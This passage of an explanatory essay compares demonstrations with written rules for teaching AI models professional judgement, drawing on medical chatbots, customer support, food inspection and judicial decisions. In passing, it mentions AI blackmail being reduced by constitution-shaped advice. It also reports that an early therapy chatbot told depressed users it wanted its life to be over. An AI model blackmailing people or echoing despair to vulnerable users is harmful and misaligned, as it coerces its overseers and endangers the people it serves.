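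None of these studies measures tact directly. A researcher could do so by showing clinicians pairs of responses that meet the same criteria and asking which one they would rather a patient received. If clinicians answering independently usually chose the same one, they would be responding to something the criteria had missed.

### Chatbots trained on clinicians' examples

Google's Med-PaLM was an early success for demonstrations in medicine. Karan Singhal and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to write example answers to patients' questions and kept 40 of them. They used these to adjust a short string of numbers placed before each question, without changing the model's weights. Clinicians judged 92.6% of the resulting answers consistent with scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% before the adjustment and 92.9% for answers by clinicians. The underlying model already had extensive medical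 knowledge, so the examples probably taught it more about how to answer than about medicine. Today's models give good medical answers without this step.

Therabot's developers at Dartmouth College tried three kinds of demonstration to train the therapy chatbot, which project leader Nicholas Jacobson described to *MIT Technology Review* in 2025. They began with conversations from online mental health forums. When a user told that version about feeling depressed, it tended to reply that it was depressed too, and sometimes that it wanted its life to be over. The team then used transcripts of real therapy sessions, but the new version often produced little more than "mm-hmm" and "go on", or clichés such as tracing a user's problems to their mother. The developers got good results only after they wrote their own dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that helps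 people change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

From the forum posts, the model had learned the norm of a different role. Saying "I feel like that too" can be kind and proper between people who share a problem, but it is wrong for a therapist. The transcripts showed the right role but, like the oncologist's, left out tone and expression. In a chat window, "go on" appears without either, and a model that keeps repeating it is over-imitating.

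An expert who writes a dialogue can put into words what a therapist would have conveyed with a look, and can leave out the mistakes therapists make on bad days. But her imaginary patients react as she expects, and she can include only what she thinks of. The Therabot dialogues also followed an established treatment with its own manuals, so written principles shaped them, much as Claude's constitution shaped the rewritten advice that reduced blackmail. Therabot's history is therefore better evidence about which demonstrations to use than about whether demonstrations work better than rules.

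This is also an interview account, not a controlled comparison. The models available to the team improved enormously after it started in 2019, which may explain part of the progress. A fair test would train separate copies of one current model on forum posts, transcripts and expert-written dialogues of equal length, and give another copy only a treatment guideline in its prompt.

Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) tested the finished chatbot in a randomised trial with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 used Therabot and 104 stayed on a waiting list. The table gives the average fall in symptom scores over those four weeks. Each condition has its own scale, so scores can't be compared across rows.

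| Condition | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.13 | 2.63 |
| Anxiety | 2.32 | 0.13 |
| Eating-disorder concerns | 9.83 | 1.66 |

The differences remained at eight weeks. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist. Staff supervised the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice.

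These are large benefits for a chatbot, and the ratings suggest that users found its manner acceptable. But the comparison group was on a waiting list and received nothing, so the trial can't separate the effect of the expert dialogues from that of using any sympathetic chatbot. Patients' improvement also doesn't establish that clinicians would agree with Therabot's responses, because a therapist can help someone while breaking a professional norm. The 13 corrections show that Therabot sometimes did break one.

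### A support assistant trained on staff conversations

The best field evidence comes from customer support, where tact also matters but a manager can count how many problems each employee solves. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, built on a version of GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, each labeled with its outcome and whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant could therefore learn what distinguished the best agents without anyone writing those differences down.

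Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced resolved about a third more, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the wording of chats. After the assistant arrived, weaker agents changed how they wrote more than strong agents did, and the two groups' messages became more alike. Weaker agents pasting in the suggestions could explain this, but during outages, when no suggestions appeared, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before its introduction. They had apparently learned something from the suggestions, so a model may be able to pass on a practice that its best practitioners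 never explained.

The study didn't compare the assistant with a better manual, so it doesn't show whether written guidance would have helped as much. The decline among the best agents suggests a similar risk in medicine, where a model trained on many people's conversations may offer an expert something worse than she would have written, and she may accept it when she is busy.

The investment firm Bridgewater Associates compared instructions with training on experts' judgements. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), a column by Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times*, reports that Bridgewater wanted models to pick out news and documents relevant to its investment decisions. Leading general models were right about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. A smaller model, fine-tuned with the firm's experts and data, was right about 85% of the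 time. The figures come from the firm, and deciding what is relevant to an investor is more a skill than a norm. Even so, the large gap suggests that Bridgewater's experts left a lot out of their prompts.

### Who supplies the demonstrations

Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI now pay doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write examples and rubrics for AI developers. Those professionals know what they are selling, but employees whose ordinary work becomes training data may not have agreed to that use. In the customer-support study, an assistant trained on the best agents' conversations helped their weaker colleagues most, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether such workers should be paid for their data. O'Connor points out that staff who fear replacement can keep what they know to themselves, so employers who need tacit knowledge will need their trust. Recorded consultations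 also involve patients, who came for treatment and may have revealed things about their families. Weber and Taneja hold that a developer must establish a lawful basis for recording, and the rights of everyone recorded, before observation begins. Removing names may not be enough, since a rare illness and a few family details can identify someone. Expert-written dialogues avoid most of these problems, but they leave out real patients' reactions, including those no expert would think to invent.

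## Legal discretion in inspection, charging and judging

Officials who apply the law often have to justify their decisions to outsiders, whereas doctors seldom have to justify how they paced a conversation. A restaurant can contest an inspector's citation, and a defendant can appeal against a judge's ruling. A model that learns legal judgement therefore needs both to reach the decisions an expert would reach and to give reasons that a reviewer can check.

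### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers use "rule" in a narrow sense and contrast it with "standard". "Do not drive above 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. Legislators who write a rule do most of that work before anyone drives, whereas a standard leaves it to a court to do afterwards for a particular driver and road. Rules therefore take more effort to write and standards take more effort to apply, so a rule is more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

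The public-interest stage of the *Code for Crown Prosecutors* is a standard, because it leaves the weighing until a file arrives.

Legal discretion lets an official choose between lawful options, but she must choose on relevant grounds and be ready to defend her choice. A prosecutor who could lawfully charge a fifteen-year-old shoplifter may decline because of the teenager's age. If she declines because she knows the teenager's parents, she abuses her discretion. The file would record the same decision in either case, so a model trained only on decisions could not tell the proper one from the improper one.

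### The judicial hunch

Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, gave the best-known account of judging as tacit knowledge in a 1929 article, *The Judgment Intuitive*. He described studying all the evidence and arguments, brooding over the case, and then waiting for a hunch about the right result. He worked out the reasoning for his written opinion afterwards, to justify the result to himself and his critics. He didn't regard this as arbitrary, because the hunch came to a trained judge who had already worked through the material.

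One objection to judging by hunch is that nobody can appeal against a hunch, because an appeal court needs something to check, such as a finding of fact or a reading of a statute, and the losing party needs to know what to challenge. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom offered a partial answer in 1961 by separating how a judge reaches a decision from how she justifies it. A judge may start from a hunch as long as she gives it up when she can't write a lawful justification for it, just as a scientist may get a hypothesis from a dream as long as she then tests it.

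Published opinions give a judge's justification for a decision but usually omit the hunch behind it. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner called such justifications the "official story" of law. He argued that AI models learn this story from opinions, but not the motives and institutional pressures behind real decisions.

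That may matter less than it seems for a model learning a norm, because an official's stated reason can be a better guide to the norm than her real motive, as with the prosecutor who dropped a case on a Friday afternoon. But if a judge noticed something unfair that the conventions of opinion-writing gave her no way to mention, her opinion would omit what was most worth learning.

### Inspectors with the same code

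Food inspectors work from a much more detailed text than most judges do. The US Food and Drug Administration's model food code runs to nearly 800 pages. In *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Ho tested how consistently inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding King County applied their code, and whether reviewing one another's work would make them more consistent.

He randomly assigned half of the county's inspection staff to peer review for 16 weeks, while the rest worked as before. The peer-review group followed a weekly routine:

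1. Each inspector spent one day with a randomly chosen colleague.
2. The pair visited restaurants together and took turns leading the inspection.
3. Each of them scored violations separately, and they then discussed their differences.
4. The whole group met to discuss the items that caused most confusion, and the department used these to write guidance and plan training.

Inspectors who had seen identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. In one restaurant, for example, two inspectors saw staff make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite a violation. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, add that inspectors cited major items differently even when they agreed about the risks from the food, so some of the disagreement concerned how to apply the code. (Becky Elias managed the county's food programme.)

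The 60% refers to whole inspections, so it may make the inspectors seem more erratic than they were. If two inspectors checked 15 major items and differed on each only 6% of the time, they would still differ on at least one item in about 60% of inspections (1 − 0.94<sup>15</sup>). But one item can change a restaurant's rating, so even occasional differences matter to the owner.

Ho measured the effect of peer review by comparing more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to find and score 17 to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anyone, so the differences between inspectors also shrank. Substantial differences still remained, and the county later compared restaurants only with others in the same postal area, partly to allow for them. More citations and more agreement also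 don't prove that inspectors became more accurate, since a group can agree on being too strict.

In peer review, inspectors watched colleagues at work, heard their reasons and received new written guidance, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Inspectors did learn some things by watching. In a *Boston Review* article, Ho and Elias describe Ray Solis, an inspector with 18 years' experience who asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart. A slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak the year before. Three colleagues mentioned learning from him. Anyone could have written this practice down, so it was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

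Changing the format of the written guidance had much less effect in the same county. In 2005 the department put about half the violations on a checklist and left inspectors to recall the rest from memory. Ho, Sherman and Wyman examined 15 violations whose wording hadn't changed, using 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors before and after the switch. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (2018), the checklist had no appreciable effect on what inspectors cited, although making a violation more prominent did. The two studies cover different years and interventions, so they don't directly compare a checklist with peer review, but they suggest that an official who already has a rule may need help seeing when it applies.

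In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to discuss the sentences they planned to give. Theodore Levin, one of the Detroit judges, reported that the discussions affected a third of sentencing decisions. The federal system later tried to make sentences consistent through written guidelines instead.

### Whether a feature is present and whether a rule is broken

Suppose a block of flats bans large dogs, and a developer wants a model to enforce the ban. The developer could show people photographs of dogs and ask whether each dog breaks the rule, or ask only whether each dog is large and have a program record a violation whenever they say yes. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed that people answer the two questions differently, even though the questions seem equivalent.

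The researchers invented four codes, for clothing at an office or school, school meals, dogs in flats, and comments on an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. For each one they collected 2,000 photographs or short texts, and 20 people judged every item under each of two conditions:

- **Descriptive.** People said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person said yes to any of them.
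- **Normative.** People read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then ticked the features that justified their answer.

The descriptive condition produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For meals, the two conditions gave significantly different results on 38% of items, and on 63% of the items whose features people disagreed about. Telling people in the descriptive condition about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference.

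Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because wrongly saying that a dog breaks the rule might lead to someone losing their pet, while wrongly calling it large only misdescribes it. Some of the gap could also come from errors adding up across questions. If a labeller wrongly says yes to 5% of questions, asking three questions about an item gives a 14% chance of a false violation. People in the normative condition did report 11 of the 12 features less often, but those who had just decided that an item broke no rule had little reason to tick any.

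The same gap appeared in models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested them against people's direct judgements of whether the rule had been violated. Models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had found none. Accuracy fell by as much as it did when 20 to 40% of the training labels were corrupted, or when 50 to 95% of the data was discarded.

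A developer who turns a rule into training data or a rubric can easily make the same substitution. A model trained on prosecutors' answers to the Code's seven questions, combined by a formula, might recommend charges that the same prosecutors would not bring. Asking each prosecutor whether she would charge, and then why, would be safer and would also produce demonstrations with reasons.

The participants were paid online workers applying invented rules, so trained officials might separate facts from verdicts more strictly. But King County's inspectors showed a similar leniency after the county began posting restaurant ratings publicly. They cited fewer critical violations, even though independent observers found no appreciable change in how safely restaurants handled food. The inspectors may have become more hesitant because each citation now did more damage to a business.

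### Language models and judges on the same cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. Each participant decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions of the case, so their results are much less certain than those for a model that researchers can run repeatedly.

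Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it explicitly to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary attributes this to the model's architecture, but the experiment can't support that conclusion because it changed only the prompt. Fine-tuning on judges' decisions might have had a different effect. The experiment does show that a written instruction to consider something may not convey how much weight to give it.

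The judges weren't necessarily right, either, because the experiment had no independent measure of a just result. Posner and Saran see the judges' willingness to depart from rules as a strength, since rules sometimes produce bad results. They argue that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it decided like a student. But experience could also have made judges more confident in acting on sympathy that the law tells them to ignore.

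Judges also use discretion in ways that don't change who wins, which an experiment that records only the verdict would not capture. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025) is a conversation between Cynthia Norton, a chief bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, prompted by the study. Norton says that when binding law requires a bad outcome, she follows the law but may add a footnote explaining that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers early that they may regret not settling.

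Later work has mostly confirmed that models are consistent. In his 2026 lecture, Posner described an experiment on which state's law should govern a dispute. Judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, while newer models applied the law correctly every time. The researchers counted every departure from the law as an error, although they accepted that a judge may deliberately use the discretion a standard allows to depart from its surface meaning.

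*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one involving rape and the other violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, so a judge with a good reason for an unusual sentence would count as inaccurate.

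Consistency doesn't guarantee fairness, because a consistently biased model would treat every member of a disfavoured group equally badly. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that models deciding sexual assault cases were more consistent than human jurors and more reluctant to convict, but had the same psychological biases.

Different models can also give conflicting advice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Two people with the same problem could therefore get opposite advice because they used different products. A court that adopted a single model would remove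 that inequality, but it would also impose the model's leaning on everyone.

Results like these may depend on details of the experiment. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) finds that the experimental evidence for having models interpret contracts and statutes is brittle and often arbitrary. A model can give the same answer a thousand times to one wording of a question and a different answer when the question is reworded, so repeating one prompt is a poor test of consistency.

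### What legal rubrics cannot settle in advance

Law examiners, much like judges, apply a standard to arguments they haven't seen before. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews the evidence on grading such answers, including a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each script with a model solution but no points scheme. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale.

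Averaging helps a great deal. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. These figures fit a standard formula for the average of *k* graders who each have reliability *r*:

$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With a reliability of *r* = 0.58 for a single grader, the average of three graders would reach 0.81. A developer could likewise get much steadier verdicts by asking three prosecutors, instead of one, about each file.

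According to Nagl, a rubric written for the particular question does the most to align a model's grades with human ones. But two requirements of German examination law are difficult to meet with a list of criteria. An examiner may not mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons, even if it departs from the model answer. The examiner also may not penalise the same error twice, for instance by marking down later steps that are wrong only because of an earlier error. Nagl found no automatic grader that researchers had tested on either requirement.

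Suppose a rubric for the shoplifting case gives points for charging the fifteen-year-old because of the repeated thefts, or for not charging because of age. A trainee proposes a supervised apology and an agreement to stay away from the shop, with a charge to follow if the teenager breaks it. An experienced prosecutor could recognise this as a good answer without having thought of it beforehand, but a grader that only checks for the listed answers could not. Spangher and colleagues found that criteria recovered at least 85% of shared preference in law, but an answer that nobody anticipated may well fall in the remainder.

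Questions of degree are as difficult for legal rubrics as for HealthBench. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Chinese legal questions using 12,337 criteria written by legal experts, who were told to avoid any that depend on how far a response meets a requirement. The experts could ask whether an answer mentions the shopkeeper's fear, but not whether it gives that fear enough weight, which the two prosecutors in the original example might disagree about.

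The team also checked whether each rubric could separate stronger models' answers from weaker models' answers. If a rubric still couldn't after revision, they dropped the question. The experts had annotated 872 questions, and the finished test has 649. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it may have removed some of the questions for which good judgement is hardest to put into criteria.

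Posner found a similar trade-off when he and colleagues had models regrade law exams. He says in University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that detailed rubrics bring a model's grades closer to the professor's but leave less room for judgement when a student's answer is creative or unexpected. The researchers suggest, among other uses, flagging exams on which the model and the professor differ sharply for a second look. A prosecutor's office could flag charging decisions in the same way and leave the final choice to a person.

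### Disparities and reviewable reasons

The main objection to teaching legal discretion by imitation is that officials' past decisions were often unequal. Ho and Elias cite US judges whose rates of granting disability claims ranged from 4% to 98%. They also cite immigration judges in New York whose rates of granting asylum ranged from 6% to 91%, although the court assigned cases without regard to their merits.

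Suppose half the judges in a training set grant a certain kind of claim 90% of the time and the other half grant it 10% of the time. A model trained on all their decisions, from files that don't identify the judge, will give "grant" a probability of 50%, a policy that none of the judges follows. If the files do identify the judge or the office, the model can learn each one's habits and reproduce the disparity, but in either case it doesn't learn which half of the judges was right.

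Written rules have three advantages here. People can read them in advance and adjust their conduct, officials can apply the same text to everyone, and a reviewer can compare a decision with the text. Evidence from inspections suggests that each advantage is smaller in practice. In 2010, a New York inspector cited a cocktail bar for using raw egg white because she thought the warning on its menu was insufficient. The health department overruled her after an outcry, so the owner could hardly have known in advance what the code required. King County's inspectors treated identical kitchens differently even though they shared one code. Rules can also preserve an old disparity. For example, a rule that counts earlier arrests will weigh more heavily on people from neighbourhoods with more police.

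Reviewing a decision depends on the reasons given for it as well as on rules. German examiners, for example, may set their own standards for a task, but they must apply them to every script alike, give the essential reasons for a grade and personally reconsider it if a candidate raises a substantiated objection. They don't have to justify every point, which leaves room for tacit judgement, but the essential reasons give the candidate something specific to challenge.

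A model can produce reasons easily, but Posner warns that they may not be what determined its decision. Hutcheson's account raises the same doubt about judges. A reviewer can test a model much more thoroughly than a judge, however, because a model can be made to decide the same case afresh a hundred times. If a model recommends charging a teenager and cites the repeated thefts, the reviewer can run the same file again with only the home address changed. If the recommendation changes, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The reviewer still needs a written rule that an address is an improper ground, even if the model learned everything else from examples.

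Charging decisions offer less material for training or review, because prosecutors who decline to charge rarely publish their reasons. In England and Wales, victims can ask the Crown Prosecution Service to reconsider many decisions not to prosecute. Files from those reviews could be especially valuable training data, since they would pair one prosecutor's decision and reasons with a second prosecutor's assessment of them. However, they would mostly show decisions that victims thought too lenient, so a developer would need other sources for cases in which prosecutors should never have charged a teenager.
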